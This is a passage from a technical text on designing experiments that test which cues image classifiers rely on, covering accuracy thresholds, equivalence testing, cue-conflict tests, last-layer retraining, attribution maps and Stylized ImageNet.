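The networks trained on low-pass images did slightly better on the original photographs than on low-pass images. The networks trained on the original photographs did much worse on low-pass images, and DenseNet-121, which had the best score of these networks on the original photographs, did worst.

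Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain the asymmetry by how far an image must move in a given direction before a network's answer changes. A network trained on low-pass images has never had useful high frequencies to learn from, so its answers hardly depend on them, and adding them back does no harm. A network trained on the original photographs also uses high frequencies, so removing them can change its answer. Low-pass networks therefore work on both kinds of image, so the original photographs would be the better target for comparing the two groups.

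A network can also lose its accuracy on one variant while training on another. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on a mixture of low-pass and high-pass CIFAR-10 images, and it reached 86.6% accuracy on the low-pass images and 57.3% on the high-pass ones. After 30 more epochs on low-pass images alone, its low-pass accuracy was 87.8% and its high-pass accuracy had fallen to 10.0%, which is chance. Another 30 epochs on the mixture brought the scores back to 86.1% and 59.1%. Experimenters who continue training a network therefore have to measure its target accuracy again afterwards.

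### The asymmetry of pixel cues

Adding a cue to photographs can produce a similar asymmetry. Suppose an experimenter trains some networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and others on photographs with a few added pixels that always indicate the class. The networks trained on ordinary photographs would probably do about equally well with and without the added pixels, because the pixels hide little of the photograph. The networks trained with the pixels could fall to chance on photographs without them, as Truong and Truong's networks did on photographs without borders after training on ones whose border always matched the class.

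If the target task used clean photographs, the pixel networks would fail it, and any difference between the groups could be due only to that failure. Both groups could pass if the task used the marked photographs, one by using the content of the photograph and the other by using the pixels. The marked photographs play the same role as the Correlated digits, where both cues are present and agree.

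This suggests that, in general, the target should contain every cue that any of the networks relies on, and all the cues should indicate the correct label. A score on clean photographs is still useful as evidence of which cue a network uses. A low score can be a failure if clean photographs are the target, but it can be the expected result if they are not.

The target images must contain every cue that the networks learned, but this does not guarantee that the networks pass. The Colour-Only networks fail on the Correlated images, which contain the colours they learned, because those images also contain digits. The original photographs likewise contain higher frequencies as well as the low ones that the low-pass networks learned. Those networks tolerated the added frequencies, but only a test on the target could show this.

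### Setting the threshold

The best reference point for setting an accuracy threshold is the accuracy of networks trained on the target data. For the coloured digits that accuracy is 99.9%, so a threshold of 98% is reasonable. The same threshold would be useless on ImageNet, where the standard ResNet-50 that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used scored 76.15%.

Much looser criteria are in use. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, require their networks to perform "significantly above chance" on their own classification tasks, which is enough for their purpose of comparing independently trained networks. As a condition on the target task, it would exclude almost nothing. On 10,000 test images with ten equally common classes, the standard error of a score at chance is

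$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{10{,}000}} = 0.003$$

or 0.3 percentage points, so even 10.5% would be significantly above chance in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Overall accuracy can also hide a failure on one class. With ten equally common classes, a network can score 90% while getting every image of one digit wrong. At 98%, it could still be wrong on a fifth of one digit's images. Scoring each class separately would reveal such failures. It would also show whether the Colour-Only networks, which score 68.6%, fail almost completely on a few colours or some of the time on all of them.

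A very high threshold can also select networks by the cue they use. If the experimenter required 99% on the Correlated digits, all the Colour networks would pass and probably all the Digit networks would fail, because digits are harder to recognise than colours. Even a 98% threshold would leave only the more accurate Digit networks, which may not be typical of their group.

It is better to change the training settings for all the variants, for example by adding more epochs, and then score new networks. More epochs might bring the Digit networks above 98%, but they are unlikely to help the Colour-Only networks, because those train on plain squares with no digits. In every case, the experimenter should report each group's average score, lowest score and number of failed networks.

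Requiring every network to score at least $\tau$ also limits the accuracy gap between any two networks to $1-\tau$. With a threshold of 98%, the gap is at most two percentage points, which may be small enough. On a harder task with a threshold of 75%, one group could pass with 76% and the other with 95%, so the experimenter has to check separately that the groups are about equally accurate.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

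A common check is to test for a difference between the two groups and treat them as equal if the result is not significant. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, a paper on adjusting sound by conversation, explains that failing to detect a difference does not prove that two models are equivalent.

A non-significant difference in accuracy does not show that two groups of networks solve the target task equally well. Suppose that two groups of three networks differ by 2 percentage points in average accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points within each group. An ordinary t-test finds no significant difference (p = 0.18), but the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 4.6 points, so the true gap could easily be 4 points. Training fewer networks makes the test more likely to miss a real gap, so a weaker experiment is more likely to pass this check.

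An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter first chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter. As *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) sets out, the null hypothesis is then that the true difference $\Delta$ is at least that large:

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < \delta$$

The procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one against $\Delta \le -\delta$ and one against $\Delta \ge \delta$. The groups count as equivalent only if both tests reject. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval

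$$\hat\Delta \pm t_{0.95,\hat\nu}\,\widehat{SE}$$

to lie between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. Here $\hat\Delta$ is the observed difference between the group averages, $\widehat{SE}$ is its standard error, and $t_{0.95,\hat\nu}$ is the 95th percentile of the t distribution with $\hat\nu$ degrees of freedom. In the invented example, the interval extends to 4.6, so the groups are not equivalent within 2 points or even within 4.

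To apply this to the Digit and Colour networks, we assume a standard deviation of 0.5 points across the five Digit networks and almost none across the five Colour networks. The difference is 2.2 points and its standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.22$. With about four degrees of freedom, the 90% interval runs from 1.7 to 2.7 points, so the groups are equivalent within 3 points but not within 2. The difference is also statistically significant, which is compatible with equivalence because a real difference can be too small to matter.

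*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a similar case with real data. It compares listeners' ratings of two models on a five-point scale, using a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.229, which excludes zero but lies within the margin.

The margin needs a justification, because almost any two groups count as equivalent if it is wide enough. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) sets its margin at 0.03, twice an empirically measured tolerance of 0.015. For dataset variants, the experimenter could stop training some networks early to find the smallest accuracy gap that affects the similarity measure under study. The margin should be smaller than that gap.

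*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that the data support instead of choosing one, so readers can judge whether a gap of that size matters. For the Digit and Colour networks, under the assumptions above, that margin would be about 2.7 points.

### How many seeds to train

The sample size in these tests is the number of trained networks, not the number of test images. For example, the two Digit networks that scored 98.5% and 97.8% differ only in seed. If we treat each of 10,000 images as an independent observation, the standard error of the difference is about 0.19 points, so the gap of 0.7 points is highly significant. The test correctly finds that one network is more accurate, but this is not evidence that the training data had an effect.

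The required number of seeds depends on how much accuracy varies between them. Suppose that both groups have the same true average and a standard deviation of $s$. For an 80% chance of establishing equivalence at the 5% level, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx 17\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

networks. With $s = 0.5$ points and a margin of 1 point, this gives just over four, and the correction for small samples raises it to five or six. Halving the margin to 0.5 points quadruples the estimate to about 17. If the true averages differ by 0.5 points and the margin is 1 point, each group needs about 12 or 13 networks, because less room remains between the true difference and the margin.

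Five seeds per variant, the number Smith and colleagues used in their main experiments, can therefore be enough when accuracy on the task varies little between seeds. With the same spread, the three runs that Athanasiadis and colleagues used would support only a wider margin. A few pilot networks can give a first estimate of $s$, but an estimate from three or four networks is unreliable.

### What a pass leaves open

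The target test set for the coloured digits contains only matching combinations of digit and colour, so a network that recognises shape perfectly and one that recognises colour perfectly would both score 100%. Adding more images of the same kind would not distinguish them.

Real networks are not perfect, so the scores might seem to offer a clue. Suppose that a network follows colour on a share $w$ of the images and shape on the rest, and that it is as accurate with each cue as the Colour and Digit networks are. Its expected score is

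$$A_T = 1.000\,w + 0.978\,(1-w) = 0.978 + 0.022\,w$$

Going from complete reliance on shape to complete reliance on colour raises the score by only 2.2 points. The Correlated networks' score of 99.9% would correspond to $w \approx 0.95$, as expected if they rely mostly on colour. But a network could also reach 99.9% by combining the two cues on every image and using colour to identify the digits that are hard to read, or by learning shape better than the Digit networks did.

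## Checking which cue a network uses

The target test set cannot distinguish a network that uses shape from one that uses colour, so an experimenter has to change one cue, leave the other alone and see how the network's answers change.

### Keeping, removing, randomising and opposing a cue

Suppose the task is to recognise digits and the cue under test is the background colour. The experimenter can use four kinds of test image. In the first, the cue is the same as in training, so a 7 has the colour that goes with 7. In the second, the cue is removed, and every digit is on the same neutral background. In the third, the cue is randomised, and each background is drawn from the ten colours at random. In the fourth, called a cue-conflict test, each digit has a colour that belongs to a different digit.

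The table gives the accuracy of two idealised networks, one that uses only colour and one that recognises every shape and ignores colour.

| Test images | Pure colour network | Pure shape network |
|---|---|---|
| Colour kept | 100% | 100% |
| Colour removed | 10% | 100% |
| Colour randomised | 10% | 100% |
| Colour in conflict | 0% | 100% |

The two 10% figures have different causes. Without colour, the images don't differ in the cue the colour network uses, so it always gives the same answer, which is right for one digit in ten. With random colours, its answers vary, and one background in ten happens to match the digit.

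Removing a cue is the hardest of these tests to interpret, because the cue's absence may itself affect the network's answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used images whose top half shows a 0 or a 1 and whose bottom half shows a harder object. They point out that a network may treat a blacked-out top half as a 1, since a 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0. The conflict test avoids this problem because every cue is present and has a value that appeared in training.

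A simple score for reliance on colour is the accuracy when the cues are aligned minus the accuracy when they conflict:

$$S = A_{\text{aligned}} - A_{\text{conflict}}$$

The pure colour network scores $1 - 0 = 1$ and the pure shape network $1 - 1 = 0$. Real networks misread some digits, but this need not distort the score. Take the earlier example of a network that follows colour on a share $w$ of the images and shape, with 97.8% accuracy, on the rest. Its score is

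$$S = [w + 0.978(1-w)] - 0.978(1-w) = w$$

Going from pure shape to pure colour changes accuracy on the target test set by only 2.2 percentage points but changes $S$ by 100.

The score can also be worked out from a test with random colours. If all ten are equally likely, a tenth of the images are aligned and the rest conflict, so

$$A_{\text{random}} = 0.1\,A_{\text{aligned}} + 0.9\,A_{\text{conflict}}$$

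Bahng and colleagues' networks scored 100% on aligned images. When colour matched the label in 99.9% of the training images, their accuracy on randomly coloured images was 10.4%, which gives $A_{\text{conflict}} = 0.4\%$ and $S = 0.996$. At match rates of 99.7%, 99.5% and 99%, $S$ fell to 0.74, 0.31 and 0.12.

The score alone does not fully show which cue a network uses. A network that guesses gets 10% on both tests, the same score as a network that classifies perfectly by shape, so both accuracies should be reported along with the difference. A network may also get a conflict image wrong without following the colour, for instance because the combination is unfamiliar. Counting how many wrong answers match the colour's class, as Scimeca and colleagues did with their drawn objects, separates the two kinds of error. A network may also weigh both cues on every image, with colour deciding the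 answer only when the digit is hard to read, so a score of 0.3 does not mean that the network switches to colour on 30% of images.

### Congruent, neutral and incongruent images

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) offer a good model for such tests in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*. They trained networks to distinguish the two classes in each of the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and added a shortcut to 30% of the training images. In one version, the shortcut was a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. In another, it was a faint pattern of noise over the whole image.

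They then made three versions of the test photographs. Every image had the shortcut of its own class in the congruent set, the shortcut of the opposite class in the incongruent set, and no shortcut in the neutral set. Networks trained in the ordinary way did very well on congruent images and poorly on incongruent ones.

The neutral set makes it possible to split the score into what the shortcut adds and what it takes away:

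$$A_{\text{con}} - A_{\text{inc}} = (A_{\text{con}} - A_{\text{neu}}) + (A_{\text{neu}} - A_{\text{inc}})$$

If a network gets 95% of neutral images right, a helpful shortcut can raise its accuracy by at most 5 points, while a misleading one can lower it by up to 95. Comparing congruent images only with neutral ones can therefore miss a strong reliance on the shortcut. When Dagaev and colleagues compared training methods, they converted accuracies to log odds, a scale on which a rise from 98% to 99% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 67%.

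Their aim was to prevent shortcut learning. They first trained a very small network, on the assumption that it could learn little except shortcuts, and then gave each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ the weight

$$w_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $p$ is the small network's probability for the right class. A larger network trained with these weights learned mostly from images that the small one found difficult, and its accuracy was similarly high on all three test sets. Using a large network to set the weights worked much less well. From the small network's weights, a simple classifier could tell with about 91% accuracy which images had a shortcut. From the large network's weights it managed 70%, which is no better than assuming that no image had one.

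Dagaev and colleagues also ran a removal test on a version of coloured MNIST. A ResNet-56 trained on coloured digits scored 99.9% on coloured test images and 38.4% on ordinary ones. A network that used only colour would have scored about 10% on the ordinary images, so this one had probably also learned something about shape. Its score on those images had a standard deviation of 12.8 points over ten runs, so a single run would have given only a rough idea of how much it had learned about shape. A linear classifier trained on the same coloured digits scored higher on the ordinary images, at 61.7%.

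### Three different claims about a cue

"The network uses colour" can mean that colour is decodable from its activations, that colour affects its output, or that the network cannot be accurate without colour. Colour can be decodable without affecting the output, and it can affect the output even if the network would be accurate without it.

Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with Waterbirds show how a cue can affect a network's output without being needed. They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of the dataset in which the background matched the type of bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird type and background. In images without a background, the groups differ only in the type of bird.

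| Background matched in training | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row often misclassified birds when the background was misleading, so the background affected its output. But it could classify birds without a background almost as well as the network in the top row. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern when they reversed the task, so that networks classified the background and the bird was the misleading cue. Networks trained on images in which the bird and background always matched had a worst-group accuracy of 36.1% on full photographs and 92.7% on backgrounds alone.

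This can happen if the network adds the evidence from the bird and the background. Suppose the bird contributes 2 points towards the right answer, and the background contributes 3 points for or against it. The total is 5 when they agree, 2 without a background and −1 when they conflict, so the network is wrong only in the last case. Kirichenko and colleagues found that their networks' output for a full photograph was close to the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the background alone.

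A cue can also be decodable and have no effect. Probes are classifiers that test for decodability, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the property it is meant to detect. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a study by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes were highly accurate for properties that the network did not need for its task.

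Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared decoding with direct intervention in a vision transformer they trained to count the black shapes in an image. Such a network keeps a separate set of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image, and one more token that it uses to produce its answer. The researchers copied a token's activations from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the count changed.

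In the last layers, a probe could read the total from a single shape's token with over 90% accuracy, but copying that token no longer changed the answer. Probes did much worse in the middle layers, yet copying the token of a shape present in both images could change the answer from 1 to 2. The architecture partly explains this, since a shape's token can affect the answer only through later layers, and few remain near the end. Even so, probe accuracy cannot be used to measure a token's influence on the answer.

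In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a language model. They studied a probe that predicts from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether a statement is true. They split the activations into thousands of components and ranked them by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Removing components that ranked high on both lists changed 13–27% of the answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only on alignment with the probe changed 6%, and removing random components changed 1%.

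Conversely, a network may still represent a cue even if changing that cue leaves its answers unchanged. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) notes that a network may fail a test that masks inputs after training, even though a different final layer could have recovered the information.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues based a method on that possibility. They took a network trained on data with a shortcut, froze every layer except the last, and trained a new last layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut did not predict the label. A last layer can only reweight what the earlier layers compute, so if accuracy rises, the information must already have been in their activations.

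One of their tests used coloured MNIST with five colours and five classes of two digits each. They trained a small convolutional network and measured its worst-group accuracy before and after replacing the last layer.

| Training images with their class's colour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

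In the bottom row, colour predicted the class perfectly and the original network got every image wrong in at least one group. A new last layer could still use shape to reach 77.3%, well below the 94.5% scored by a network trained without any link between colour and class. This is compatible with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training can make the less favoured cue harder to decode, because a cue can become harder to decode without disappearing.

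It is less clear that the network learned shape because shape predicted the label. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on only the top halves of the two-part images, which showed a 0 or a 1, and then trained a new last layer to classify the bottom halves. It reached 92.5% accuracy when the bottom halves showed other handwritten digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for photographs of cars and trucks. The earlier layers had never been trained on the bottom objects, but features that distinguish a 0 from a 1 were evidently enough to distinguish a 7 from a 9.

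For the handwritten digits, decoding accuracy was about 99% with the original networks, which were trained on both halves with a perfectly predictive top. This was clearly better than with the control. For clothing and photographs, accuracy was about the same as with the control. High decoding accuracy is therefore evidence that a network learned a cue only if it exceeds the accuracy with a comparable network that had no chance to learn that cue. For a Colour network, the Colour-Only network would be a natural control.

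Pretraining raises the same problem. On Waterbirds, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, but the network had already been trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet network reached 88.7% with only a new last layer trained on Waterbirds, so most of the information about birds was there beforehand. Without pretraining, worst-group accuracy was only 53.9%. The evidence is better for photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the spurious cue. A network trained from scratch reached 85.0% with a new last layer, compared with 73.1% using ImageNet features alone.

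Later studies confirm that retraining the last layer helps, but they qualify the explanation. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the improvement came mainly from a better balance of groups in the retraining data. Retraining on data with the same imbalance as the original training data did not help. They also note that the method works only if the network has learned both cues. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that earlier layers are often much more useful than the last ones when the test data differ from the training data, so a cue that is hard to decode from the last layers may be easy to decode from earlier ones.

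Retraining the last layer does not necessarily eliminate the shortcut either. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.86% to 92.55%, but questions whether such a gain means that no unwanted cues still affect the predictions. On ImageNet, Kirichenko and colleagues used a new last layer to increase the share of answers based on shape rather than texture from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on stylised images gave 81.4%.

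If a Colour network still represents digit shapes, comparing activations could show that it is similar to a Digit network, even though the two networks give different answers whenever colour and shape conflict.

### Attribution maps and the watermark experiment

Behavioural tests require the experimenter to know the cue and be able to change it. Feature-attribution methods seem to avoid both requirements. They score each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to the network's output, and the scores can be displayed as a map. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that such maps highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and concluded that the network was relying on it.

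Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this kind of inference with three variants of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. They laid a translucent watermark over the upper part of 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the confounded variant, half of each in the balanced variant, and no images in the third. They trained convolutional networks of the same architecture on each variant, with five random initialisations for each of five data splits.

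The performance measure is AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog image a higher score for "dog" than it gives a random cat image. The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100, so guessing would give 50.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.32 | 78.98 | 86.32 |
| Balanced | 88.68 | 88.59 | 89.24 |
| No watermark | 84.73 | 87.09 | 89.77 |

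A network that used only the watermark would have an AUROC of 0.80 on the confounded test set and 0.50 on the other two. In the confounded set, a random dog has the watermark and a random cat lacks it with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. They tie with probability 0.32, and ties count half, so the AUROC is $0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80$. The confounded networks did better than this on all three test sets, so they also used the animals' appearance. But they lost 13 points when the watermark stopped being informative, while the balanced networks lost almost nothing.

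Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to the networks: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method from the horse study. They used the same test photographs with and without the watermark. For each map they took the absolute value $a_i$ of every pixel's score and calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area:

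$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i} a_i}$$

Here $W$ is the set of $D_w = 1{,}983$ pixels that the watermark covers, out of $D = 16{,}384$ in the image. A value of 1 means these pixels are, on average, as important as the average pixel in the image. A value of 2 means they receive about 24% of the total importance, although they make up 12% of the image.

The middle columns of the next table give the average RIW for cat images with the watermark. The last two columns compare only the confounded and balanced networks. They show how much of the variation in RIW across all test images depends on which variant a network was trained on, and how much depends on whether the image has a watermark.

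| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark | Explained by training | Explained by watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 2% | 61% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 2% | 70% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2% | 68% |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 3% | 70% |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 3% | 67% |

The first column of RIW values does not stand out, as it would if the maps showed which networks had learned the shortcut. The confounded networks had slightly higher values than the balanced ones, and the difference was statistically significant for every method. But training explained at most 3% of the variation, and the networks never trained on a watermark had the highest values. Someone who saw only one map with a bright watermark could not have told which kind of network it came from.

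Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how much the watermark stands out in the image. A basic edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave an RIW of 1.79 on the same cat images. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

Two further experiments support this conclusion. In one, the researchers reversed the encoding of brightness, so that high numbers meant dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed as well as before, but with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. The other experiment used photographs of animals and vehicles, with overall lightness as the shortcut. Most methods assigned more importance to lightness in bright images and less in dark ones, whichever variant the network had been trained on. The exception was Deconvolution, which gave lightness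 extra importance in both darkened and brightened images, but only for the confounded networks.

### The case for attribution maps

Defenders of attribution can reply that Clark and colleagues used the wrong standard when they tested whether highlighted pixels carry information about the label. A map is supposed to show what affected the output, and a watermark can do that without being informative about the label. For example, a balanced network might estimate the watermark and subtract it to recover the part of the photograph underneath, in which case the watermarked pixels would affect the output. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

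The watermark seems to have affected even the networks that had never been trained on it. Their AUROC fell from 89.8 without watermarks to 87.1 when half of each class had one, and to 84.7 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. On average, the unfamiliar watermark seems to have made images look more like cats to these networks. This only partly defends the maps. Moving from balanced to confounded test images changed these networks' scores by about 2 points, compared with 13 for the confounded networks, but the maps put the two groups in the opposite order.

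The 3% figure also understates the maps' sensitivity because it covers images with and without the watermark, and the large difference between them adds to the total variation. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors, using only cat images with the watermark, gives about 11% for Integrated Gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. One map is still a weak basis for judging a network, but averaging over many images could make the judgment reliable.

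Taking absolute values also discards information. A pixel that counts towards "dog" gets the same importance as one that counts equally against it, although a network that had learned the shortcut should consistently treat the watermark as evidence for "dog". Clark and colleagues also used only the default settings of each method and one type of network. The reference image used by Gradient SHAP partly explains the effect of reversing brightness. The method scores pixels relative to this image, which here was all zeros. Zero meant black in the original encoding and white in the reversed one, and a pale watermark differs much more from black. The two maps therefore show importance relative to different colours, and the result depends on an arbitrary choice of reference.

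The best evidence in favour of attribution comes from studies that compare networks on the same images. Schoop, Wedin and colleagues (2022), in *IMACS*, trained one network on photographs of five kinds of flower and another on a version with a watermark on half the sunflower images. When half the test images in every class had the watermark, the first network was 95.1% accurate and the second 79.6%. Attribution scores for patches containing the watermark were near zero in the first network and high in the second, sometimes higher than for the sunflowers.

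Clark and colleagues found the opposite for networks trained without watermarks, and the way Schoop and colleagues calculated the scores may explain the difference. Schoop and colleagues used gradients to choose a few candidate patches, then blurred these in various combinations and recorded how the prediction changed. Their method is therefore partly a behavioural test, so its agreement with another behavioural test is less surprising.

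Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, used saliency maps to check whether networks relied on a watermark. They trained networks of one architecture to distinguish horses from zebras, and varied the share of training zebras with watermarks. For each part of the image, such as the eyes, the mane or the watermark, they averaged the LRP scores and then took the absolute value, so scores of opposite sign cancelled out. They then ranked the parts by importance. The watermark ranked clearly high once about 15% of the training zebras had one. Even when 25% had one, accuracy on test images with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points.

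Every network was tested on the same images, so the prominence of the watermark cannot explain why its rank rose. But the study trained only one network for each share, so some of the changes could be chance. The claim that the maps revealed the shortcut before accuracy did also depends on a weak behavioural test. A network that relied entirely on the watermark scored 100% on the watermarked test set, so the horses in that set must have had no watermark. Hinns and Martens were therefore comparing congruent images with neutral ones, the comparison that is least sensitive when a network is already accurate. Testing horses with the watermark added might have revealed the shortcut as early as the maps did.

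Both studies came out before Clark and colleagues' experiment, and neither checks whether a watermark that is equally common in all classes would also get a high score. They support using maps to compare a network with a control trained on a different variant, and to suggest cues that nobody has thought to test. An experimenter would still have to change the suggested cue and see whether the network's answers change.

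## Shape and texture in photographs

The best-known use of this design on photographs is Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which an object's texture no longer predicts its class. Texture is harder to manipulate than a background colour, because it has no single value that an experimenter can set. A network's reliance on texture is also harder to measure, and researchers still disagree about how to measure it.

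### Building the dataset

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built the dataset with style transfer. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.) Style transfer uses a neural network to keep the layout of one image while giving it the surface appearance of another. They repainted every ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur keeps its outline and main contours, but its fur takes on the brush strokes of an unrelated painting. The photograph also takes on the painting's colours, so the procedure randomises colour as well as texture.

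To check that local texture was no longer useful in stylised images, the researchers used BagNet-9, which uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its top five predictions included the right class for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% of stylised images, even after training on them. The full ResNet-50 fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

Geirhos and colleagues then made 1,280 cue-conflict images, each combining an object and a texture drawn from the same 16 categories, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used for the training set, so that the result would not depend on a single method. Shape preference is again the percentage of shape answers among those that match either cue, excluding images whose shape and texture belong to the same category. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 22.1%. After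 training on Stylized ImageNet, the same architecture chose the shape 81% of the time. AlexNet and VGG-16 gave similar results.

The comparison departs from the strict design only in that the stylised network had extra training that the ordinary network did not. It started from weights already trained on ImageNet and then trained for 60 epochs on stylised images. The extra training is unlikely to explain a change of 59 percentage points, but a control with 60 more epochs on ordinary photographs would have ruled this out. The researchers also report only one ResNet-50 for each kind of training, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

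### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

Ordinary photographs are the natural target task because their shape and texture cues agree. On these photographs, the stylised network has a top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which its first answer is right) of 60.18%, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary network. Smith and colleagues give the same figures. The stylised network makes about 1.7 times as many errors, so any threshold close to the ordinary network's accuracy would exclude it.

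Stylised images would be no better as a target. Smith and colleagues report that the stylised network classifies only 56.18% of them correctly, a lower share than for ordinary photographs. The ordinary network does far worse on stylised images, and its top five answers include the right class only 16.4% of the time. Smith and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues did not necessarily train the stylised network to be competitive on its own task, so better training might narrow the gap.

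Because of this gap in competence, comparing the two networks' activations or errors gives limited evidence about which cues they use. Their error consistency on ordinary photographs could not exceed 0.64 even if they relied on the same cue.

The change in shape preference is less vulnerable to this problem. A network that guessed would match shape and texture equally often and score 50%. Poor competence could therefore explain a rise from 22% towards 50%, but not a score of 81%.

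Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary and stylised images together, and it reached 74.59% accuracy on ordinary photographs. Comparing this network with one trained only on ordinary images comes much closer to meeting the target-task condition. However, texture was still useful for classifying the ordinary photographs in its training data, so the training did less to discourage the network from using texture.

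### Doubts about the cue-conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the cue-conflict images favour texture. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the image than the shape does. The textures also contain colours and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape.

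Burgert and colleagues also distinguish a network's preference for a cue from its reliance on that cue. A network might follow texture when shape and texture conflict because the texture is more prominent, yet depend mainly on shape when it classifies ordinary photographs.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in a sample of these images. The participants identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. ImageNet-trained CNNs, by contrast, matched the texture more often than the shape. When they could answer with any ImageNet class, they matched the texture in 21% of images and the shape in 4%. Restricting them to the test's own categories raised these figures to 30% and 20%, so about half the answers still matched neither cue.

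An unfair set of images could make the ordinary network look more biased towards texture than it is, but it is a much weaker explanation for why two networks with the same architecture score so differently on the same images. If fairer images quadrupled each network's odds of choosing shape over texture, the ordinary network's score would rise from 22% to 53% and the stylised network's from 81% to 94%. The ordinary network would no longer appear biased towards texture, but the two scores would still differ by 41 points.

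### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, most of which a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of patches and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disturbs the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges.

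The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but one was trained with a basic recipe and the other with a modern one that included longer training and much stronger augmentation.

| Suppressed cue | People | ResNet-50, basic | ResNet-50, modern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape (3 × 3 shuffle) | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
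| Local shape (6 × 6 shuffle) | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |
| Texture (smoothing) | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Colour (greyscale) | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape and is not inherently biased towards texture. The improvement under the modern recipe suggests that training can change this reliance even when the architecture stays the same. But the recipe also included erasing parts of images and pasting in parts of others, which the researchers acknowledge may simply prepare a network for shuffled patches.

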